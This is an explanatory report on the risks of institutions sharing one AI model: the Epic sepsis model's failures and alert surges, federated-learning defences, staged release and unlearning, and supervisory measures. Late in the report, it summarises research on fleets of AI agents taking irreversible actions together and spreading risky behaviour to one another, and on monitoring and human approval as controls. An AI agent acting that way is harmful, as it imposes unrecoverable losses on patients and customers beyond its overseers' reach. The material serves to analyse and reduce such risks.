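There is a well-documented case of one model suddenly sending far more alerts at many hospitals at nearly the same time, whereas nobody has traced a market crash to a shared AI model. The hospital model, the Epic Sepsis Model, scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic built it into its patient-record software, which more than half of American hospitals and health systems used at the time.

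The vendor Epic developed version 1 of its sepsis model with records of more than 400,000 hospital visits and stays at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model was a logistic regression with fixed weights. Hundreds of hospitals ran it, but they did not learn from one another through it. The case is therefore good evidence about monoculture and common shocks, but only indirect evidence about shared learning.

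Every customer received the same flaw in Epic's sepsis model. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, it alerted staff to nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor ordered treatment or tests.

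The model had therefore learned partly to predict what doctors already suspected. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later research in which the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before a patient's first treatment or test. An alarm like this is a poor safeguard against a mistake that doctors share. If doctors at ten hospitals all overlook an unusual form of sepsis, they won't order the tests that would raise the score, and none of the ten alarms will sound.

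Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic also disputed that the model was secret. A representative quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* said customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs.

### The surge of alerts in 2020

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted version 1's alerts before and during the first wave of COVID-19. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, based in Ann Arbor, New York, Boston and St. Louis. The researchers counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, at most once per patient per day.

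| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

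From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The average hospital went from about 40 alerts a day to 57.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. This explains part of the increase in the share of patients with alerts, but not the increase in the number of alerts. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14%. The timing also suggests a second cause. Patient numbers fell mostly in the first two weeks, when alerts rose little. Over the next three weeks, patient numbers barely changed, but daily alerts rose by 44%.

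The extra alerts may have been correct. COVID-19 made many people dangerously ill, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They mention dataset shift as a possible cause, meaning that incoming patients no longer resembled those in the training data from 2013 to 2015. They also point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. Many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, so it may not have suited patients with a virus.

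Wong and colleagues aligned the hospitals by their first COVID-19 case instead of by date, which could make the surges look more simultaneous than they were. But their data end on 25 April 2020 and run to the sixth week after the first case. If all four hospital systems contributed data for the sixth week, each had its first case by mid-March, so the surges must have largely overlapped.

The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals, but the smaller ones varied more, even though all ran the same model. A small hospital's figures are more easily affected by chance, and its mix of patients may have changed less.

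The study didn't include hospitals using a different model for comparison, so it can't show how much of the surge came from sharing one. Almost any alarm that responds to fever and fast breathing would probably have sounded more often that spring. In Toronto, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tested a different model on past records from seven hospitals and also detected a shift in the data in April 2020 (*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, 2025). They found local shifts too. When one hospital changed how often it ordered certain blood tests, the model became worse at predicting deaths among some of its patients.

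The University of Michigan turned off its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. It could do this without involving Epic or the other hospitals. But it acted only after the surge in alerts had become a nuisance. If the model had instead produced fewer alerts and missed more cases, nurses would have had much less reason to complain.

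### Version 2 and local training

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system can train it on its own patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe this training at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system with nine hospitals in the study. Epic developed the model with data from three other health systems and set its structure, inputs and training settings. The Boston team then trained it on about 250,000 local visits and stays. In this process, no hospital's results return to Epic or reach another customer, so version 2 is still not shared learning between hospitals.

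*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, each of which had trained the model locally.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the study | One academic | One academic | Six academic and community | One safety-net |
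| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis (positive predictive value) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The model had its highest AUROC at MetroHealth, but its alerts were right less often there than in Oregon because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. Among 1,000 patients in Oregon, 64 have sepsis. With a threshold that catches 60% of cases, the model finds 38 of them and wrongly flags about 112 other patients. Among 1,000 patients at MetroHealth, 18 have sepsis, and the model finds 11 of them and wrongly flags about 40 other patients.

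Hospitals can't simply copy each other's settings, because the same model at the same threshold can give staff quite different alarms at different sites. Epic suggests starting with a threshold of 25, which would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan but more than 60% at Emory, with more false alarms.

The results don't show whether local training gave the four systems models that make different mistakes, which would protect them against failing together. Version 1 used the same weights everywhere, and its AUROC at these four systems still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a wider spread than version 2's. Differences between patients are therefore enough to make one model perform very differently across systems. Testing whether the local versions err on different patients would require running all four on the same records, but Wong and colleagues kept each system's patient data separate.

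They also couldn't measure what local training contributed, because no system in their study used the model without it. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the model without local training at three Tufts hospitals near Boston. It scored an AUROC of 0.86 and caught 62% of cases at a threshold of 25, which is within the range of the locally trained versions. The patients and methods differed, though, so this doesn't prove that local training is useless. In the Toronto study, models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals but not the other way round, so the need for local training may depend on where the shared model was trained.

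Some weaknesses remain after local training because the versions share a design. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour until a complete blood count result is available. At the four systems, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases began in that hour without a result, so the model gave no reliable warning. If something delayed blood counts across a region, every hospital with version 2 would have more such patients at the same time.

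Local training also creates fewer versions than there are hospitals. Epic counted 731 hospitals in 95 organizations using version 2 in August 2025. Mass General Brigham trained one model for its whole system. If other organizations do the same, there are about 95 local versions, and hospitals that regularly send patients to each other may often share one. More than 100 organizations still used version 1, which has the same weights everywhere.

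Version 2 improved on its predecessor at all four systems and depends less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a larger fall, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis.

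Dutta and colleagues also show that the number of sepsis cases depends heavily on the definition used. In the same 198,494 visits and stays, they counted 5,832 cases under a definition common in research and 2,366 under one based on a federal quality measure. If hospitals in a federated network recorded sepsis by different definitions, their updates to the shared parameters would conflict even if their patients were identical.

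### How alerts could strain a region

Each alert takes staff time, and most are false. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff using version 2 would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. If nurses at one hospital could properly check 50 alerts a day, they could manage the 40 that an average hospital had before COVID-19, but not the 57 it had three weeks after the first case.

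Hospitals can mute repeated alerts, but this may suppress correct ones. Tuttle and colleagues checked, for every two-hour period of a patient's stay, whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. Judged this way, the model's AUROC was 0.62 instead of 0.86, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts for patients who then developed sepsis. Wong and colleagues still recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. During a surge, hospitals would have more reason to mute alerts, but also more seriously ill patients who might need them.

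Hospitals could run out of intensive-care beds if doctors responded to the extra alerts by moving more patients into them. Suppose ten hospitals each have two free intensive-care beds. If one hospital needs five, it can send three patients to its neighbours, which have 18 free beds. If all ten need five, 50 patients compete for 20 beds and transfers don't help. A drug wholesaler would have a similar problem if all ten hospitals doubled their antibiotic orders in the same week.

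Only some of these links have evidence behind them:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Patients change at many hospitals, and alerts rise | Observed at 24 hospitals in 2020 |
| Alerts overload staff | Nurses' reports at one health system |
| Muting hides later, correct alerts | Simulated with past records from three hospitals |
| Alerts fill intensive-care beds and cause transfers | Conjecture |
| Strain at one hospital reaches its neighbours | Observed after cyberattacks, not after AI alerts |
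| Alerts use up the supply of antibiotics | Conjecture |

There is also some evidence against the conjectures. Sepsis rates at the four systems stayed about the same after they switched to version 2. The study counts a case as sepsis only if a doctor orders antibiotics and a culture, so a large increase in treatment would probably have raised the rate. But the four systems were replacing one alarm with another in ordinary conditions, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen in a surge.

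The evidence on neighbouring hospitals comes from attacks with ransomware, software that locks an organization's computers until it pays. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that attacks have diverted ambulances and appear to make emergency departments near the affected hospital more crowded. Attacks can also hit many hospitals at once. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* describes the 2017 WannaCry virus, which infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service and led to diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and delayed cancer care.

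### Failure cascades

A hospital can also come to depend on an AI system so much that losing it causes trouble. For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) interviewed 35 people who develop, use, manage or regulate AI in English health care. Some worried about what he calls failure cascades, in which a problem spreads quickly through a system of care and leaves people few chances to step in.

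One example was a system that reads scans in seconds. A clinic that used to wait weeks for results might reorganize its appointments so patients get an answer before they leave the room. If the software fails or its maker goes out of business, the clinic can't easily switch to another product, and every later step that relied on the quick result is delayed. Macrae uses the term failure isolators for features that help people notice a failure and keep it from spreading. His interviewees wanted each AI system to have a narrow, clearly specified job that staff could regularly audit. Michigan's ability to pause its sepsis alerts also fits his definition.

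The interviews took place between 2019 and 2021 and record people's concerns. They aren't evidence that such cascades have happened, or of how often they would happen. The closest evidence for that comes from two failures in 2024 that did not involve AI models.

### CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet services to detect ransomware attacks. Their paper, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly concerned patients, including access to medical records, scans and fetal monitors.

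Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. Staff had to repair each computer by hand, whereas a hospital can pause a sepsis model with one decision. Tully and colleagues inferred the failures from outside, did not confirm them with the hospitals, and did not measure harm to patients. Some hospitals may have had backups that kept care going.

The outage was a common shock, since every affected computer received the same update directly from CrowdStrike. The hospitals in the study used Epic's record software, and some probably ran its sepsis model. The study doesn't examine this, but those that lost access to their records may have lost their sepsis alerts too, even if they had carefully trained the model on local patients.

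The attack on Change Healthcare did more lasting damage to hospitals' finances. The company, part of UnitedHealth Group, handled 15 billion health-care transactions a year, including insurance claims and checks on patients' coverage. Ransomware disabled much of its system on 21 February 2024. Three weeks later, the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals (*Change Healthcare Cyberattack Significantly Disrupts Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances*, 2024). Of these, 94% reported financial effects and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. Nearly 40% said patients had difficulty getting care because insurers were late to approve it. The association represents hospitals and had an interest in showing the damage, and badly affected hospitals may have been more likely to answer.

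Payment records give a firmer figure for some of them. *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025) describes University of Minnesota research on nearly 4,400 hospitals. Among the 11% that received emergency federal money, income from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, fell by an average of 66% in the first six weeks compared with a year earlier. These hospitals had applied for help, so the average hospital probably lost less. But more than 300 others had losses at least as severe and received nothing. These were more likely to be rural and independent of large health systems.

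Much of the money was delayed rather than lost. *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Medicare income at the hospitals that received relief rose above the previous year's level in April and May. A delay can still be dangerous for a hospital with small reserves. *How Change Healthcare hack affected a hospital's financials*, also from Becker's, reports that Powell Valley Healthcare in Wyoming was waiting for payment on $10 million in claims in late April and had enough cash for only 21.8 days, compared with a target of 60.

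In the survey, 67% of hospitals said switching to another claims processor was difficult or very difficult, and 81% said their workarounds had been only somewhat successful. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* attributes the differences between hospitals to factors such as their cash reserves, how heavily they relied on Change Healthcare, and whether they already had another vendor.

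## Technical ways to keep the gain and limit the shared failure

When Change Healthcare failed, a hospital that already used a second claims processor could send its claims through that one. A sepsis model trained with nine other hospitals has no such simple backup, because useful knowledge and faults arrive in the same parameters. Engineers can filter what members send, let them adapt what they receive, keep several models, release changes slowly, or prepare to undo them. Each measure protects against only some causes of shared failure.

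### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces the average of institutions' updates with a rule whose result a few extreme values can't change much. This limits the spread of failures between institutions. *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (2026) describes robust aggregation as the most common defence against corrupted updates.

The simplest such rule is the coordinate-wise median. For each parameter, the server sorts the members' values and takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two. Suppose four hospitals of equal size send 0.50, 0.48, 0.52 and 9.0, and the last value comes from a software error. The mean is 2.63 and the median is 0.51. The median would still be 0.51 if the error had produced 9,000.

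Using the median also protects against smaller, persistent faults. When three of the ten hospitals installed the faulty record software, averaging left the parameter for recent surgery at 0.26 instead of 0.50. The median would have been 0.50. But if six hospitals had installed the software, the median would have been −0.30, the fully wrong value, while the average would have been 0.02. The median therefore doesn't protect against a common shock that misleads most members.

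Taking the median can also discard correct information. Suppose the fourth value is −0.40 instead of 9.0, and correctly describes patients at the heart hospital from the first averaging example. The median is 0.49, almost what it would be if the heart hospital had sent nothing. The server receives only the number, which isn't enough to determine whether it reflects a fault or unusual patients.

Taking the median discards all knowledge that only one member has. In the transplant example, nine of the ten hospitals leave the parameter unchanged, so the median change is zero in every round. This blocks the fault, but also everything true that the other hospital has learned about transplant patients.

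Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this loss with 20 simulated members, all honest and working correctly, that learned to recognize handwritten digits. They made each digit rarer than the one before it and compared groups whose members had similar data with groups whose members had different data.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
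|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The median lowered accuracy by about one percentage point when members had similar data and by 18 points when they didn't. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, accuracy this low corresponds to learning the two or three most common digits and ignoring the rest. In a hospital network, a model that failed this way would ignore rare diseases. *ProDiGy* (2025) likewise warns that large differences between honest members can look like misbehaviour, and *LEAN* (2026) avoids telling the two apart by assuming that every member is honest.

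One remedy is bucketing. The server puts members into random groups, averages the values within each group, and takes the median of those averages, which vary less than the original values. But if ten hospitals form five pairs, three faulty hospitals can spoil three pairs, a majority, whereas the median of all ten values would have withstood them. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) confirms that such steps add computation and can reduce the number of faulty members a rule tolerates. Pairing doesn't help the transplant hospital either, because the averages of four of the five pairs still show no change.

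Centred clipping, the last rule in the table, limits how far each member can pull the current value. Suppose this value is 0.45 and the limit is 0.10. The three ordinary hospitals pull by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.07, and the server cuts the faulty hospital's pull from 8.55 to 0.10. The new value is 0.51. The heart hospital's pull would shrink from −0.85 to −0.10, so it would still count for something. A faulty member keeps the same limited influence, though, and can use it again in every round. (Real systems apply the limit to a member's whole update instead of to each parameter.)

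All these rules need a federation with enough members for a faulty one to stand out. Many medical federations have between two and six members, and with two the median is the same as the average.

### Local fine-tuning and personalised models

Members can also correct the common model after they receive it, as hospitals do when they fine-tune version 2 of Epic's sepsis model locally. Personalised federated learning makes this adaptation part of the joint training. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* (Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods. In FedBN, members share most of the network, but each keeps its own settings for rescaling data as it passes through, which can compensate for differences between scanners. Ditto gives each member a complete model of its own but penalises that model for moving away from the common one.

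In Ditto, member $k$ looks for the parameters $v$ that minimize

$$F_k(v) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v - w\rVert^2$$

where $F_k$ is the error on its own records, $w$ is the common model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single parameter, if the error grows with half the squared distance from the member's own best value $w_k^{*}$, the answer is

$$v = \frac{w_k^{*} + \lambda w}{1+\lambda}$$

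The heart hospital's best value was −0.40, and plain averaging gave a common value of 0.32. The hospital would use −0.04 with $\lambda = 1$ and −0.33 with $\lambda = 0.1$.

The same formula shows how much of a fault reaches each hospital. One hospital's miscoded surgical patients left the common value at 0.42 instead of 0.50. With $\lambda = 1$, a hospital with correct records would use 0.46, which halves the error. Local training corrects less of the error for kinds of patients a hospital has rarely seen. A hospital with no transplant patients, for example, has no records to pull the transplant parameter away from the common value, so it takes on the whole error in that value.

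Hindawi and colleagues show why a member might want a local version. They trained a federated model across three sites to mark multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, and at one site compared it with a model trained only there. The local model's markings overlapped more with an expert's (a Dice score of 0.88 against 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match). The federated model found more of the lesions, 89% against 85%, but only 74% of what it marked was lesion, compared with 90% for the local model. They suggest that fine-tuning could recover the lost precision, though they didn't test it, and warn that it could also make a model forget what it had learned from the other sites.

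The Toronto study of seven hospitals tested fine-tuning, but on records gathered in one research database rather than in a federation. Subasri and colleagues trained models to predict death within two weeks, then retrained only the final layer for each hospital. Fine-tuning a model built for the same type of hospital, academic or community, helped at six of the seven. At the remaining hospital, leaving out one particular other hospital's data gave the best result. Adding more data from community hospitals made the model steadily worse for academic ones.

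*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an approach between one common model and many local ones, in which the server groups similar members and combines updates only within each group. A fault then stays inside its group, but each group has less data, and a member unlike all the others still has no suitable group.

Better local accuracy doesn't guarantee that hospitals will make mistakes on different patients. The Toronto study didn't measure joint errors. In the earlier experiments, image models failed together more often when only a final layer was retrained than when all their parameters were adjusted.

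### Deliberate diversity

A network could instead deliberately train several models so that one is likely to be right when another is wrong. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether this is possible with only one data set. They try to limit what they call conjunctive error, in which all $k$ models misjudge the same person $x$.

Let $q_x$ be the probability that a model trained on a randomly drawn data set gets $x$ wrong. If $k$ models each learn from their own independent data set, the probability that they all get $x$ wrong is $q_x^k$. With $q_x = 0.1$ and three models, that probability is 1 in 1,000.

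How close a network can get to this with one data set depends on why the models fail. Training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters, so another run on the same data would sometimes have judged $x$ correctly. In other cases the data contain nothing useful about people like $x$, so every run fails.

The main theorem deals with failures from random choices. It requires a training method that is "pointwise replicable". This means that if the random choices stay the same but the data set is replaced by another from the same population, the prediction for $x$ changes with probability at most $\rho$. Suppose the network trains $k$ models on the same data, with new random choices each time. If $q_x$ is below one half, then

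$$\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ models misjudge } x) \;\le\; \big(2q_x + \sqrt{\rho}\,\big)^k$$

for at least a share $1-\sqrt{\rho}$ of all possible data sets.

This method produces varied models even though it is so consistent. If changing the data set hardly affects the prediction, the random choices must largely determine whether it is correct. A model that is usually right about $x$ must be right under most random choices, so several new choices are unlikely to all be bad.

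With $q_x = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the bound is 2.7% for three models and about 6 in a million for ten. It holds for at least 90% of possible data sets, but a hospital network has only one data set and can't tell whether the bound holds for it.

Replicability also takes a lot of data. The amount needed generally grows at least roughly in proportion to $1/\rho^2$, so halving $\rho$ takes about four times as many records. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a network with no other reason to want replicability would usually do better to split its data.

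For example, ten hospitals could form two groups of five and train one model in each. Suppose a model trained by all ten has a 6% chance of misjudging a certain patient, and each smaller model has a 9% chance. If the smaller models fail independently, the chance that both misjudge the patient is 0.8%. This helps if the patient gets both readings, perhaps because every hospital runs the second model as a check. If only one model sees the patient, splitting raises the risk from 6% to 9%. Splitting also does little for patients who are hard for any model, since both groups' models will probably misjudge them.

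Neither method helps when the data lack the necessary examples. Suppose one patient in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can recognize only if it has seen at least one such patient. A hospital with 1,000 records has a 37% chance of having none. If ten such hospitals train separately, the chance that all ten lack an example is about 1 in 22,000. If they train one model together on their 10,000 records, the chance that it lacks an example is the same. In this example, shared learning therefore leaves the risk of total failure unchanged and almost eliminates failures at single hospitals. Training more models on the same records would not reduce the risk of total failure, but every additional 2,300 records would cut it by 90%. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this limit.

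They prove their results but don't test them on real data. The results cover yes-or-no predictions and assume that every case has a fixed correct answer. They also assume that the training records represent the people the model will be used on, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to a new virus.

Products from different vendors may still make the same errors, because the vendors may have started from the same foundation model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a foundation model has a blind spot for a certain kind of patient. Products built on a model with the blind spot misjudge such a patient 90% of the time, and other products 2% of the time. If three vendors start from independent foundation models, the probability that all three products fail is 0.13%. If they share one, it is 7.3%, even if each vendor fine-tunes its product separately. Cohen and colleagues show that sharing a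 randomly chosen foundation model can never make joint failure less likely in this setting. Similar training data can have the same effect without a shared model. To find out whether products make different errors, a buyer has to test them on the same cases.

### Staged release

A network can also give a new version of a model to only some members at first, so that two versions are in use at the same time. This limits how far a fault in an update spreads, whether it began in one member's data or in the vendor's code. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the approach for fleets of programming agents, so that a bad update reaches only a small share of them. The protection lasts only until every member has the new version.

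The members that keep the old version also serve as a comparison group, which the study of the 2020 alert surge lacked. If two of ten hospitals have a new version and alerts rise only there, the version is the likely cause. If alerts rise at all ten, the patients have probably changed. The two groups should be similar at the start. In a federation, they also have to stop averaging their parameters together during the trial, or a fault in the new version will spread to the hospitals that kept the old one.

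A trial of a new AI version at a few hospitals reveals large faults much faster than small ones. Suppose each hospital has four sepsis cases a week and the old version catches 60% of them. If the new version catches only 20%, two trial hospitals would have a good chance of revealing this in about two weeks. If it catches 50%, the usual statistical calculation suggests they would need about 30 weeks. Running both versions on every patient, while showing staff the output of only one, would speed up the comparison. A fault that affects only a rare type of patient, or appears only in an epidemic, might not show up at all.

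Delaying a good update means missing cases it would have caught. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a new version catches an additional 0.2 cases per hospital per week, and a 5% chance that a fault makes it miss two more. Holding it back from eight of the ten hospitals for two weeks means missing about 3.0 cases on average because of the delay, and avoids missing about 1.6 by limiting the spread of a possible fault. The network would therefore catch more cases on average by releasing the update everywhere at once. But if the update is faulty, the hospitals miss 40 additional cases in those two weeks without staging and eight with it. Staging reduces the average number of missed cases only if the chance of a fault is above about 9%, although hospitals that mainly want to avoid large joint failures may choose it anyway.

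Delay matters most when patients are changing. Subasri and colleagues simulated a model that retrained when incoming patients no longer resembled earlier ones, and found that it did better during COVID-19 than a model that stayed fixed. They report an AUROC difference of 0.44, which is hard to believe because even if the updated model had been perfect, the fixed one would have scored only 0.56, little better than chance. It is more credible that retraining helped than that it helped this much. In ordinary conditions, delaying an update for a short trial may do little harm, since their best schedule updated the model only every 120 days.

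### Records, rollback and unlearning

If a fault gets through, staff need to know where it came from. For a federated model, they need a record of which members took part in each round, what they sent, and which version they started from. For a skill library, they need a record of each program's author, its revisions, and the other programs that call it. These records shorten the time a fault lasts but don't prevent it. They also conflict with the privacy practice of discarding updates once the server has applied them.

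Rollback means restoring an earlier version of a model, which is easy if someone has saved the file. A model with 19 million parameters takes up about 76 megabytes, so saving every version from a 40-round training run would need about 3 gigabytes. But the system that Hindawi and colleagues used kept only the parameters from the last round. Additional rounds helped some sites and harmed others, and the harmed sites could not go back to an earlier round that had suited them better.

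Rolling the shared model back to a saved version discards everything the network has learned since, including what healthy members contributed. It also doesn't fix models that other institutions have distilled from the faulty one, or records that the fault has already distorted.

Removing one member's influence while keeping everyone else's is much harder. Subtracting the updates that the member sent is not enough. Suppose the surgery parameter started at 0 and each hospital moved it halfway towards its own value in every round. After 20 rounds it is at 0.42, and the second hospital's updates have lowered it by a total of 0.68. Subtracting them gives 1.10, more than twice the correct value of 0.50, because the other nine hospitals' updates corrected for the fault in every round and those corrections are still included.

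Retraining from an earlier version without that member remains the reliable remedy. Machine unlearning methods aim for the same result with less work. *Fed-FBD* (2026) proposes building the model from separate blocks. When a member returns a block, it overwrites the stored one instead of being averaged into it. This is meant to keep members' contributions apart and make "surgical unlearning" possible.

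This separation reduces accuracy. When members' data differed only mildly, the method came within 0.8% to 4.0% of federated averaging on three sets of medical images and within 5.9% on a fourth. When the data differed more, successive members kept overwriting each other's blocks with incompatible versions. On images of blood cells, the AUC fell to 0.452, worse than chance. The gap was generally smaller when each member had more images, so small hospitals would probably lose the most accuracy in exchange for being able to withdraw.

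### Prevention and monitoring

Nagaraj and Lee doubt that finding and undoing faults can do much about the worst losses. They argue that only prevention or less shared dependence lowers the minimum loss that a common shock imposes on a fleet of agents. In simplified notation, their formula for this minimum is

$$H\left[\phi_0 + g\,(1-c)\,(\phi-\phi_0)\,\frac{q}{\alpha}\right]$$

The harm from one irreversible action, such as a payment that nobody can recall, is $H$. An agent takes the action with probability $\phi$ if a shock occurs and the agent is exposed to it, and with probability $\phi_0$ otherwise. The probability of the shock is $q$, the share of agents exposed is $g$, the strength of prevention is $c$, and the share of worst outcomes under consideration is $\alpha$.

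With their illustrative numbers, the minimum is 0.304 when every agent is exposed and nothing prevents the action. Exposing only a fifth of the agents lowers it to 0.069, and so does prevention that is 80% effective. In practice, prevention might mean requiring a doctor's approval before a triage assistant can finalize an urgent decision, or sending large transfers through a separate system without AI agents.

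Limiting exposure works less well if agents influence one another. In an extension of the model, exposed agents can draw others into the same risky behaviour. If each draws in 0.8 others on average, an initial exposed share of 20% grows to about 44%. Restricting which agents can message which others is then another way to lower the minimum.

The formula has no term for monitoring because Nagaraj and Lee assume that monitoring detects an irreversible action only after it has happened. Their conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption. They accept that detection and reversal work well against reversible harm confined to individual agents. Neither case covers shared problems that can be stopped. The University of Michigan stopped one locally when it paused its sepsis alerts in 2020.

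The model also treats the shock as a single event, whereas many faults do harm week after week. A missed case of sepsis may be irreversible, but noticing the fault can still prevent the next one. Suppose a common fault occurs $p$ times a year and costs each of $n$ hospitals $h$ cases a week. If monitoring shortens the time to find and stop it from $T_0$ to $T_1$ weeks, it saves

$$p\,n\,h\,(T_0 - T_1)$$

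cases a year. With one fault every two years, ten hospitals, two additional missed cases per hospital per week, and detection after two weeks instead of ten, monitoring saves 80 cases a year. Another 20 still occur before anyone notices, and only prevention would avoid those. The saving grows with the number of hospitals, so a shared fault makes monitoring more valuable, provided that a discovery at one hospital leads all of them to act.

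Monitoring is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs its expense and the harm from false alarms, and if it detects a fault in time to prevent that harm. The Toronto system compares patients over 14-day periods without waiting to learn who died, which is quick enough for a fault that lasts months. In the fire-sale example, 20 funds sell within seconds of reading a report. A monitor that needs a minute would be too late to prevent those sales, so a limit on how much each system can sell must be set beforehand.

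## What supervisors can measure and require

A fund that limits how much its trading system can sell in a minute gives up some profit, while other funds get much of the protection. A fund that chooses its own limit will probably set it too high. Choosing a model raises the same problem, because an institution that adopts a popular model doesn't bear all the harm that a joint failure would cause. The institution can pass every check on its own accuracy and still make the network more fragile.

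### Two banks and a better model

Suppose two banks have jointly trained a model that decides who gets a loan, and each must choose whether to use it or keep its own older model. Each older model fails in 10% of years and the shared model in 8%, and different models fail independently. A failure costs each bank using the model $100 million in bad loans. If both banks are hit in the same year, each loses another $20 million because both must sell similar assets at low prices, and borrowers whom neither bank can serve lose $100 million.

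The table shows average losses per year, in millions of dollars.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Borrowers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both run their own models | 10.20 | 10.20 | 1.00 | 21.40 |
| A runs the shared model, B its own | 8.16 | 10.16 | 0.80 | 19.12 |
| Both run the shared model | 9.60 | 9.60 | 8.00 | 27.20 |

Each bank does better with the shared model whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Both end up better off than before, but the chance that they fail in the same year rises from 1% to 8%.

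When bank B follows bank A, it saves $0.56 million a year but adds $1.44 million to bank A's losses and $7.20 million to the borrowers'. Economists call such costs to others externalities. A supervisor who examined either bank alone would see its failure rate fall from 10% to 8% and have no reason to object. The total cost is lowest when one bank keeps its older model, but neither bank wants to do so.

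### What a supervisor would need to see

A register could show which institutions share a model. For each important decision, it would need to list the model and its version, the foundation model it is built on, any network whose updates it incorporates, and the date of the last update. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial institutions to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. But banks that average parameters among themselves might appear there only as customers of whoever hosts their server.

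Surveys provide less detail. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey published in October by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK financial firms behave. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 46% had AI agents that could act within set limits, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures don't show how many of the agents run on the same model.

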